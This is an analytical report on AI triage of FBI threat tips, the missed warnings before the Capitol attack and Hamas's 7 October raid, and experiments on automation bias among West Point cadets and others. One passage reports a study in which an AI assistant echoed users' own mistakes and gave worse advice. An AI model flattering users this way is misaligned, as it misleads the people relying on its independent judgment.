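The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, has found serious failures in how the FBI follows up on tips and threats. Its 2024 audit examined a sample of 327 incidents involving suspected child sexual abuse and identified 42 (13%) that needed the FBI's "immediate attention", according to Axios' *FBI still failing to properly handle child sex abuse cases, watchdog says* (2024). The problems included a lack of investigation, missed reports to other agencies and poor sharing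 of tips between field offices. Better ranking at the call centre would not solve these problems, because they arise after a tip has been passed on. The audit also covered only one kind of crime and several stages of the work, so the 13% is not a miss rate for the tip line.

An earlier audit shows that rechecking assessments can fail when the FBI is slow to act on the results. DOJ OIG (2020) reviewed how the FBI assessed possible homegrown violent extremists between October 2012 and September 2018. Nearly 40% of the assessments flagged for problems "went unaddressed for 18 months after deficiencies were known", according to the audit as quoted in TheBlaze's *DOJ watchdog finds serious flaws in FBI's past handling*. The FBI accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations. A program that rechecked closed tips would need staff and a deadline for handling the tips it flagged, or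 a similar backlog could build up.

The inspector general has also examined the FBI's adoption of AI, though not the accuracy of its tip software. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assessed whether the bureau was complying with a law meant to speed up the use of AI in intelligence. It found that the FBI was in the early stages of integrating AI. The bureau had set up an ethics council and was compiling a full inventory of its AI, but by September 2024 it had not finished assessing what AI it needed. It also had not sent Congress a progress report due in June 2023.

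FBI staff told the auditors that vendors could add AI to their products without the bureau knowing, so employees might use it without any internal review. One official was concerned that vendors do not have to get independent tests of their models' accuracy. The tip software should be easier to check than a commercial product whose code is hidden from the buyer. In the 2023 inventory, the Department of Justice reported that contractors had helped to build the software, but that the agency had access to the code and could test the software and audit its performance.

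In early December 2026, DOJ OIG's *Ongoing Work* listed no audit of the tip line or of the FBI's use of AI. The FBI projects it listed included a review of a DNA database and the annual check of information security.

The FBI has also been slow to complete the safeguards for high-impact AI described in the section on Homeland Security. The bureau had 139 approved uses of AI by August 2026, compared with the 50 listed in its inventory published that January, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). It had not completed the risk-management requirements for any of the nine deployed high-impact uses in that inventory, and the Justice Department missed the April deadline. Those uses include facial recognition, so the delay is evidence about the FBI's testing in general more than about its tip software.

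### Claims of speed and a missing error rate

FBI leaders mostly describe AI's benefit as speed. Christopher Raia, the deputy director, said the bureau was using AI to identify threats and act on them faster (CBS News, *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*, 2026). A month later, Patel said the FBI had more than 140 uses for AI and had reduced its response times (Casiano, *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries*, 2026).

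An average of 4,300 tips a day is about 180 an hour. If the centre could assess tips only at that rate, a day with 7,000 would leave 2,700 waiting at midnight, and the last of them would wait another 15 hours. Ranking could bring a warning about an attack that morning to an examiner within minutes. But a threat with a low score could wait longer than 15 hours, even if the average response time improved, because new tips with higher scores would keep going ahead of it.

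Patel also credits AI with preventing attacks. In May 2026 he said the FBI had stopped a "school massacre" in North Carolina after AI helped it triage a tip, the Washington Examiner reported. The software may well have helped, but one success does not show how often it fails. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know what score the software gave the tip, how long the tip would have waited without it, and how soon the attack was due. Patel wrote that AI had "no role at the Bureau" when he arrived, although the FBI had been using the tip software since 2019.

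His only accuracy figure was for translation. He wrote that current models translate with 80% accuracy, so linguists can concentrate on the other 20%, but they can do that only if they have a way to identify which 20% is wrong.

The FBI has not published a miss rate for the tip software, and the inventories don't give one. When FedScoop requested records, the FBI blacked out much of what it released, including a section on "scores" that may concern the software's performance. The 2019 emails mention two tips that the new workflow would have closed, but the specialist described the sample as "very small". The miss rate would depend on how many important tips were in the test, since two errors would be 10% of 20 tips but 1% of 200. The FBI's 2020 privacy assessment of the tip database does not mention AI.

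Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* reports that critics want error rates measured under the FBI's working conditions and evidence that the bureau checks for changes in performance over time. The FBI could produce some of these figures from its own records. If examiners assess every call and online tip, the bureau can count how many of the tips they sent to a field office had received low scores from the AI. The comparison would be fairest if examiners made some of their decisions without seeing the score.

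This would not reveal threats that both the software and the examiner missed. For those, the FBI would need the spot checks and planted test threats described earlier. It would also need these checks and tests for social media posts below the threshold, because no examiner has read those posts.

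## Missed warnings in January 2021 and October 2023

People in government had read specific warning signs before rioters broke into the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Agencies often buy triage software because they fear a different failure, in which a warning sign goes unread.

An agency fails to detect a threat if nobody there sees a warning sign. It fails to believe the threat if somebody sees the sign but judges it harmless, as FBI staff apparently did with the Parkland tip. It fails to report the threat if somebody takes the sign seriously but the warning does not reach a person who can act in time. Better search and ranking mainly help with detection.

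### What the collectors saw before 6 January

On 29 December 2020, counterterrorism analysts at Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) sent an urgent request to the office's open-source collectors, who search social media for threats. They wanted any sign of violence at the protests planned for 6 January, when Congress would certify the presidential election. They wrote that the information would be worthless by 7 January. The department's inspector general later reconstructed these events in *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022).

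By 3 January, five collectors had logged posts about using weapons and targeting police and the Capitol. One user claimed there would be too few officers to stop all the armed people coming. Others said they were ready to sacrifice themselves.

The collectors also discussed the posts among themselves. On 2 January, one who had found a map of the Capitol's entrances and exits wrote that "people are actually going to try and hurt politicians". His colleague agreed. They expected managers to order overtime but did not discuss writing a report. Later that evening, another pair joked about posts that called for hanging Democrats. Shortly before 3 a.m. the next day, one of them listed talk of storming Congress, bringing guns and dying for the cause. They still thought an attack unlikely, though one admitted he "could be proven wrong".

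On 4 January, a collector found that people already in Washington were posting as if "they are going to battle". Collectors told each other to stay safe, and some planned to stay at home on the 6th, but the office published no intelligence product about the threat of violence before the attack.

### Why they did not report it

Under I&A's rules, a collector could report a post that met any one of three tests. The post could contain a true threat or incitement rather than hyperbole, add to what the office knew about a known threat actor, or show a risk of violence at a time of heightened threat. The collectors generally applied only the first test. They thought nobody could storm the Capitol, so they classed posts about storming it as hyperbole. One collector found posts by the Proud Boys, a far-right group involved in violence at two earlier election protests in Washington. These might have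 met the test for known threat actors, but a colleague rejected them without considering that test.

Inexperience contributed to this. Sixteen of the 21 collectors had been in the job for less than a year. Two of their colleagues had spent a few weeks putting together the only formal course, whereas the office's training academy takes about six months to develop one.

Nearly all of them also pointed to the criticism of their work on the 2020 Portland protests. After that criticism, a manager reviewed the 366 reports from that summer and the office withdrew 23 of them, about 6%. (The inspector general says the reports date from 25 May to 4 August 2020. Reynolds and Patel give an end date of 24 August, but the inspector general's must be right because the manager finished his first review on 7 August.) The manager was in charge of the collectors, so an outsider might have withdrawn more.

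Twenty-two of 24 staff in the collectors' branch told the inspector general that this scrutiny had affected how they approached 6 January. Some described a "pendulum swing" from reporting almost anything to being afraid to report. Their previous leaders had pushed for reports on anything related to violence, but the new ones wanted a report only when collectors were confident that a threat was real. On 3 January a collector wrote to a colleague that "our threshold is just very high now". The higher threshold reduced false alarms but meant the office would miss more real threats.

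### The report that came two days late

One collector did submit a draft before the attack. It was about a person who had arrived in the Washington area and was looking for somewhere armed people could park.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January, 8:59 a.m. | The collector submits the draft for review |
| 10:27 a.m. | A colleague rejects it as hyperbole |
| 10:54 a.m. | The collector replies that the department's lawyers have cleared it by phone |
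| 6 January, 12:16 a.m. | The lawyers confirm their advice in writing |
| 2:15 p.m. | Rioters breach the Capitol |
| 5:22 p.m. | A supervisor asks the intelligence oversight officer for a required second clearance |
| 7 January, 2:02 p.m. | The oversight officer clears the draft |
| 8 January | I&A publishes it, after a supervisor asks for both clearances again |

The inspector general found no evidence that the supervisors did anything with the draft in the 14 hours between the written legal advice and the breach.

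The counterterrorism analysts checked the planned protests against eight indicators of violence and found seven fully or partly present. They had found five for Portland the previous September, and the office had published that analysis. This time they only briefed the department's leaders, on the morning of 6 January. The official who ordered the analysis said two days was too little time to publish it. But the analysts had been asking for threat information since 29 December, and the following week they produced a similar product on the presidential inauguration in three days.

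Police did receive some warnings. I&A staff emailed threat information to local partners on at least five occasions, and GAO counted 26 threat products about 6 January from various agencies, two of them from Homeland Security. I&A staff disagree about whether a report from their office would have changed the outcome. According to Just Security, a Senate committee found that the FBI and Homeland Security had shared the collectors' mistaken belief that nobody could storm the Capitol. Officials expected protesters to fight counter-protesters, as had happened at earlier protests.

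Better search software would mainly have found more posts like the ones the collectors had already dismissed. A ranking model trained on the office's own decisions would have flagged almost everything if those decisions came from the summer, or almost nothing if they came from the autumn.

An AI writing assistant might have been more useful. On 4 January, a collector and the others on her shift agreed that some posts threatening police met the threshold for a report. She was about to finish work and thought she had no time to write one, so she emailed screenshots to the next two shifts, whose collectors decided the posts were hyperbole. If an assistant had drafted the report in two minutes, she could have submitted it while her own shift still supported her. But it would then have gone through the same slow reviews as the 5 January draft, which needed only a supervisor who paid attention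 to the date.

In February 2021, I&A again let the collectors' branch publish reports without outside clearance. This saves time before an attack but removes a check on the kind of reporting that caused the trouble over Portland.

### What Israel had before 7 October

Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in its October 2023 attack on southern Israel. Israeli intelligence already had a copy of the plan, which it called "Jericho Wall" and which described a mass raid on the Gaza Division, the army formation that guarded the border. Accounts of the military's inquiries differ on when Israel obtained the plan. Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* gives 2018, and JNS, a news service, gives 2022. The German broadcaster DW reports that military intelligence did not know of the plan in May 2021, which fits the later date. Ynetnews and JNS report that intelligence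 officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the chief of staff did not know it existed.

Officers dismissed the plan largely because they thought Hamas did not want a war. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that Israel believed it had deterred the group after an 11-day conflict in May 2021, but the army later concluded that Hamas had gained confidence from the fighting. According to DW, military planners expected a ground attack from at most eight border points, but Hamas had more than 60 routes.

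A noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, saw that Hamas was rehearsing the raid. When she warned the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, he called it a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. She gave another warning in late September after seeing unusual activity within Hamas. Amidror told her that a raid was unlikely and put off discussing it until after Sukkot, a festival that ended on the eve of the attack. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email from late September or early October in which she warned him and other senior intelligence officers that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper".

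The border observers, mostly young women who watched the fence through cameras, had also warned repeatedly. The Cipher Brief reports that one was threatened with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense" about a Hamas attack, and argues that officers ignored evidence because women and junior soldiers presented it.

From the evening of 5 October, Hamas members gradually activated 45 Israeli SIM cards. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, noted that along with other signs this could mean an attack, but its agents discounted it because a similar number of cards had been activated at the same time a year earlier, Michigan Public (2025) reports. At 4:30 a.m. on 7 October the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a team far too small to stop the attack went south. Military officers received at least five warning signs that night and found a harmless explanation for each, according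 to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. In November 2026 the Israeli broadcaster Kan reported that a Hamas member had also uncovered rocket launchers in central Gaza, and that officials had considered the night's activity "routine" (cited in Anadolu's *İsrail ordusu ve istihbarat birimlerinin 7 Ekim öncesi kritik istihbaratları görmezden geldiği*).

The table sorts the main signs from both cases.

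| Sign | Did anyone detect it? | Did they believe it? | Did they pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about storming the Capitol | Yes | Mostly not | Not in an I&A product before the attack |
| Armed people looking for parking | Yes | The author did, a reviewer did not | Two days after the attack |
| The Jericho Wall plan | Yes | No, officers thought it unrealistic | Not to the chief of staff |
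| Rehearsals for the raid | Yes | The Unit 8200 officer did, Amidror did not | To the Gaza Division, which put off the discussion |
| The 45 SIM cards | Yes | In part | Yes, but the response was too small |

A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reached a similar conclusion about Israel. It reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries, according to the journalist Yaakov Lappin. Israel National News reports that the panel found the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, and that professional analysis of what the army already had could have prompted an alert.

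### Fences, intercepts and AI

The "technology" that Israeli critics often blame for the failure includes a border fence with sensors, which involves no AI, and phone interception, which need not involve it. A commander who trusts the fence may find a warning of a mass raid hard to believe. According to the British radio station LBC, the military's report found that soldiers "were addicted to the precise intelligence information" they received. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, by Jones and Geist Pinfold, also criticises over-reliance on technical intelligence, but puts more weight on the agencies' deference to the prime minister's office and its mistaken assumptions.

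JNS's *Critical IDF intel systems were down on morning of Oct. 7* cites a report by Israel's Channel 12 that important Unit 8200 computers broke down on 6 October and technicians repaired them only about 90 minutes before the attack. If the report is right, the unit may have lost information that night, but a breakdown is not evidence that AI produced a wrong assessment.

The main evidence against AI comes from *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished. Two former senior commanders told the Post that the intense focus on AI was a significant reason Hamas's October 2023 attack took Israel by surprise. They said this focus had eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning", in which even junior analysts could easily brief top commanders. The analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans could not get a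 meeting with the unit's leaders in time.

The unit's leaders had cut Arabic specialists and removed several managers who resisted AI, according to three people. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier, according to one. An internal audit found that some software for processing Arabic could not interpret important slang. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings.

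In July 2026 Roni Numa, the general who leads the military's investigation into Jericho Wall, gave some support to these accounts. He said he was "very shocked" to learn that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts who understood the culture, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). The site claims in its summary that reliance on technology "caused a real-time intelligence disaster", but the article does not quote Numa describing any warning the software missed.

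These accounts make it plausible that the drive for AI made warnings harder to deliver, but they come largely from unnamed former officers, some of whom may have opposed the changes from the start. They include no example of a message that software mistranslated or ranked too low before the attack. Despite the cuts, a Unit 8200 analyst found the rehearsals. Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired general, told The Jerusalem Post that the unit had done its job by collecting the key facts and passing them to the analysts responsible for assessing them.

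### Could software have put the signs together?

The best argument for AI is that different people held different warning signs. The SIM cards, the rehearsals and the observers' reports came from separate parts of the security services, and the chief of staff had never heard of the plan. In October 2026 the Israeli news site Walla reported that inquiries into the ground forces had found an army overwhelmed by critical information that did not always reach the people who needed it (*הלקח המושתק מה-7 באוקטובר*). Software could have compared the rehearsals with Jericho Wall and shown the match to more people.

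It could also have weighed the final night's signs together. As an invented example, suppose that Hamas attacks on one night in 10,000, and that each of five signs appears on 80% of attack nights and 10% of ordinary nights. If only one sign appears, the chance of an attack is still below 0.1%, so an officer who explains it away is almost always right. If all five appear, and they are independent of one another, the chance is 77%. Officers who explain away the five signs one at a time can therefore miss a likely attack, even though each judgment seems reasonable.

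But an exercise could also produce all five signs. If Hamas holds one such exercise a year, and the signs are as likely then as before an attack, the chance of an attack drops to about 3.5%. That should still be enough to wake the soldiers on the border, because they would lose only a night's sleep in a false alarm. If analysts had already concluded from the rehearsals that an attack was ten times as likely, one night in 1,000, the chance after the same five signs would be about 27%. The result depends heavily on the initial estimate of the chance of an attack, which people have to supply, and Israeli officers believed they had deterred Hamas.

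The counterargument to the case for AI is that an analyst had already linked the rehearsals to the plan, the most important connection, without it. She told the officer responsible, who did not believe her. Lawfare calls her unit's report on the raid training "a fine example of tactical warning" and predicts that investigators will find the larger gaps in analysis and structure.

### Groupthink with software in the group

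Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts that would disturb its agreement. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) lists groupthink among the faults that Israel repeated from its failure to foresee the 1973 war, along with contempt for the enemy and trusting technology over cultural understanding.

AI can make groupthink worse when everyone uses the same system. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40% chance of dismissing a real warning. If they judge independently, all three will dismiss it 6.4% of the time. If they all follow one program's score, and the program misses 40% of real warnings, all three will dismiss it 40% of the time. Their agreement will look like confirmation, although it is one judgment counted three times. Former officers told the Washington Post that reports to senior Israeli leaders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm,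 so a commander could not have noticed that matching findings came from the same program.

The error becomes harder to correct when an agency loses language skills. If it replaces Arabic speakers with speech-to-text software, it loses the people who would have noticed that the software misinterpreted "watermelon". If the remaining staff were trained in the limits of AI, they would know that such errors happen but not which transcripts contain them.

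Some organisations try to counter groupthink by encouraging dissent. After an inquiry into the Iraq war, Britain's Ministry of Defence told its staff in a 2018 handbook that everyone can challenge a decision. Organisations can also use software for this. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, has a programme called REASON to develop AI that points out overlooked evidence and weak arguments in analysts' drafts. But the Unit 8200 officer did challenge the prevailing view, and Amidror, who was free to put off his answer, could have ignored a program's comments just as easily.

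### Where a separate ranking might have helped

In Israel, a machine ranking would have had the best chance of changing the outcome in late September 2023, after Amidror had rejected the warning and before the holiday. To be useful, it would have had to go to someone other than him, such as the chief of staff's office, and that recipient would have had to reply within a day or two. The ranking would also have had to be independent of the analysts' earlier assessments, because a model trained on years of reports describing Hamas as deterred would probably have ranked the rehearsals low.

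The equivalent moment before the Capitol attack was 4 January, when one shift of collectors wanted to report the threats against police and the next two did not. Software could have sent the disputed posts to the counterterrorism analysts who had asked for them and would soon find seven of their eight indicators present. The analysts might then have published a warning, but police would have had less than two days to act on it.

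Both systems would also have raised false alarms. One that reacted to the SIM cards in 2023 would also have reacted to those in 2022, and after several nights without an attack, commanders might have started to ignore it. This kind of escalation also doesn't require AI. A rule that any analyst can send a rejected warning to a second office would achieve much of the same effect, and according to the former commanders, Unit 8200 once had a similar custom.

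### Who had the duty to warn

Amidror denies professional responsibility for the failure. In a petition against his dismissal, he argued that "warning of war is not the responsibility of division intelligence", according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026). He also said that the officer from Unit 8200 found the exercise because he had asked her unit to look for such training, and that he had started a discussion to challenge the common view of Hamas. He did not invite her to it, according to the article. The military replied that his post included leading collection, analysis and warning in the sector. The court rejected his claims, and the military has released him from service.

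The commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, had championed its move to AI. According to Yehoshua, in *October 7 was not an accident—it was a disease*, Sariel accepted responsibility and resigned, but said the military's inquiry had overlooked the root causes. An inquiry from outside the military could examine whether AI was one of those causes. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, and that critics of the government warned that evidence could disappear in the meantime.

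Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that military intelligence is moving more of its work closer to the battlefield and trying to overcome the arrogance that contributed to the failure. Soldiers, border observers and security officials told the October Council, which campaigns for a state inquiry, that personnel are still afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*).

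## The West Point experiment on following wrong AI advice

The groupthink example assumed that reviewers always follow a program's score. In experiments, people don't always follow wrong advice, and how often they do depends heavily on the task and on how well they can do it without help. Kahn and colleagues measured this rate in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

### How the experiment worked

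Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy by comparing its wings, wing tips and tail with a guide. They began with five untimed practice rounds and received feedback after each answer. They then completed ten real rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see every feature clearly.

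After most answers, a supposed teammate offered its own identification. The researchers randomly labelled this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. The cadet could then keep or change the first answer. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no advice and could not change the answer, so the design could not measure omission errors.

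The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They had done the same task in 2022, as part of a larger survey in nine countries.

### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when a participant changed a right answer to match wrong advice from the AI. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, the researchers put the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

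The adjusted rates are about double the lower ones because they are based on different sets of rounds, not because of the adjustment. The lower rates divide the mistakes by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that used only rounds with wrong advice, 870 of them across both groups. Since about half the advice was wrong, dividing the mistakes by half the number of easier rounds with AI advice gives almost the same rates as the model.

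| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Right answers changed to match wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted rate from the model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher figures are more useful to an agency that wants to know what happens when its software is wrong. The cadets still do better on these figures, but their rate is based on only 20 mistakes and has a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%. The published rates also combine misses (accepting wrong advice that an enemy aircraft is friendly) with false alarms (accepting wrong advice that a friendly aircraft is an enemy), which have very different consequences.

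The rates for rejecting right advice, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are harder to interpret. The cadets' figure represents 229 rounds, nearly 90% of the roughly 258 in which the AI was right. If the cadets had disagreed with the AI in all 229, their first answers would have been wrong in nearly 90% of these easier rounds, yet they got 77% right in practice. The count must therefore include many rounds in which cadets were right from the start and kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

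If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, they disagreed with right advice in only about 59 rounds and rejected it in about half of those. By this rough estimate, probably few of the 229 cases were algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues concluded that people were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice, but the published counts can't support this. They do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

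Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing. The difference between AI and human advisers was negligible, at 6.5% and 6.1%. (The paper's summary table gives an overall rate of 14%, about twice what these figures imply, so the comparisons are safer than the percentages themselves.)

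Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the label were accurate, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so cadets gained nothing by relying on the label. An agency that tells analysts its software is well tested before finishing the tests could mislead its most conscientious analysts.

### A little knowledge of AI

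The experiment's design came from a survey that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The survey covered about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The researchers scored each person's background in AI using two quiz questions, their exposure to the subject, and their experience with programming and AI applications.

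People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who has used a few AI applications may have seen them work well without learning where they fail.

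These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the peak at 25% is evidence of more reliance but not necessarily of more mistakes. Only 25 people reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both quiz questions correctly. If the pattern is real, a short introduction to AI could make an agency's staff rely on it more until further training made them careful. However, the survey compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

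### Did training make the difference?

The West Point study did not train anyone either. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates what the experiment showed, and the article describes the adviser as a chatbot, although participants saw only a one-line identification. Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One that training against automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military. He and his colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove the benefit of training.

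Their case for it is plausible. Cadets study military decision-making and the responsible use of AI, and they expect to rely on it in combat. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting (79.5% compared with 61.6%), but less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system described as extensively tested. Some of the public's apparent automation bias may therefore have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

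Kahn and colleagues included practice scores in their model, and the cadets' advantage remained. This is the best reply to the objection, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone who guessed would get four or five right 19% of the time. The cadets and the public may also have differed in effort. A participant who clicked at random would switch from a right answer to a wrong one in about a quarter of the rounds with wrong advice, so even a few such people would raise the public's rate.

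The three-year gap between the surveys is another difficulty. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had not changed much since 2022. Yet they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from tools that had appeared since then. The public sample also came from nine countries. Testing American university students in the same month as the cadets would have removed both problems.

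The model gives little support to the idea that lessons about AI explain the result. Once it accounted for group membership, people with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. But the model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Cadets may have benefited from general training in making decisions under pressure, skill at the task, or the selection that got them into West Point.

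Studies in other fields are a reason not to expect too much from training. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive suggestions containing deliberate errors, and those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The course did not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

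*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested a lesson in AI literacy on people who ranked items for a survival scenario with an AI assistant's help. The lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. The assistant tended to give worse advice when it repeated more of the user's own mistakes. The West Point cadets did not face this problem because the advice they received did not depend on their answers. An analyst who tells an assistant her theory and then asks for its opinion may mistake a repetition of her theory for an independent view.

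Expertise in the task itself seems to protect people more, though far from completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Teaching analysts Russian slang may therefore help them catch bad translations as much as teaching them how language models work.

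### When the advice comes with the question

At West Point, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, instead showed the advice and the question together. They asked 295 people recruited online to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that supposedly came from either AI or humans, and half of the guidance was wrong. Three of the researchers worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

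On average, participants' answers matched the guidance for 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues infer that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. But the answers of people who never looked at the guidance would also match it more often when it was right, because they can recognise many of the faces themselves.

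In an earlier study, people without guidance classified such faces with 67% accuracy. At that rate, they would have agreed with about 27 of the 40 right suggestions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones without being influenced by them. The right and wrong suggestions therefore each seem to have swayed participants on about four faces. The gains and losses cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 66%. Accuracy was highest, at 70%, among participants who said they had ignored the guidance, and lowest, at 62%, among those who said they had always used it.

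Like the cadets, these participants followed AI and human guidance at similar rates. Among those given AI guidance, people with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones, while trust in other people had no such effect among those given human guidance. Kahn and colleagues, however, found no link between trust in AI and following wrong advice, so an agency would have little basis for choosing analysts by their opinion of AI.

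A more detailed display does not necessarily help people judge the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. With one interface, participants followed 67.8% of its right advice and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice. With another, they followed more of the right advice (77.4%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%). Participants agreed with the AI more often when using the second interface, but were not detectably better at spotting its errors.

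### Soldiers who trusted the AI less

Higher stakes may push people towards rejecting AI. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes research that Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross on approving military strikes. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from human officers, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The researchers found no automation bias. According to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), they used a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, far more than the West Point study did.

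Reluctance to approve a strike is not always algorithm aversion. Whether it was a mistake depends on how accurate the AI was compared with the officers. More detailed information removed the gap between the AI and the officers. This is encouraging if the detail helped participants check the intelligence, but less so if it only made the AI sound more convincing.

The result may not carry over to warning either. For an officer who doubts an AI's advice to strike, the cautious choice is to do nothing. But doing nothing when software marks a post as harmless means accepting its judgment. Someone cautious enough to question an AI that recommends killing somebody might therefore still leave a low-priority post unopened.

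### From aircraft to news reports

The West Point task had a definite answer that participants could check against a guide within seconds, but an analyst deciding whether a post about the lights going out is a threat, a joke or a complaint has no such guide. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, because participants could not verify the advice. Those rounds are closer to intelligence work, and people in the nine-country survey changed their answers somewhat more often in them.

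The order of events also differs. The cadets made a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, like examiners who assess a tip and then see the software's score. An analyst using a ranked queue sees the score first and may never form an independent opinion. Requiring a quick judgment before revealing the score would make the work more like the experiment, but each item would take somewhat longer.

Software that is usually right may also be harder to resist than advice that is wrong half the time. The first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the next 40, of which 12 were wrong. If analysts opened 20 posts about real attacks that the software had wrongly marked harmless, they would dismiss one or two because of the label, at the cadets' adjusted rate. If the wrong labels misled them as much as the wrong suggestions misled the very experienced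 radiologists, they would dismiss about seven more than with correct labels.

Neither rate comes from intelligence analysts. An agency could measure the rates among its own working analysts by giving them old posts whose outcomes it knows, labeled with the same error rate as its real software. Half the analysts would record a judgment before seeing the label, and half would see it from the start. The test would need many posts, because if one label in 50 were wrong, an analyst who read 500 posts would see only ten wrong labels.

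## Experiments on threats the AI does not flag

The West Point experiment could not measure omission errors. Most measurements of those errors come from flight simulators and medical screening.

### When the aid raises no alert

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do simple flight tasks on a computer. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and map were always right.

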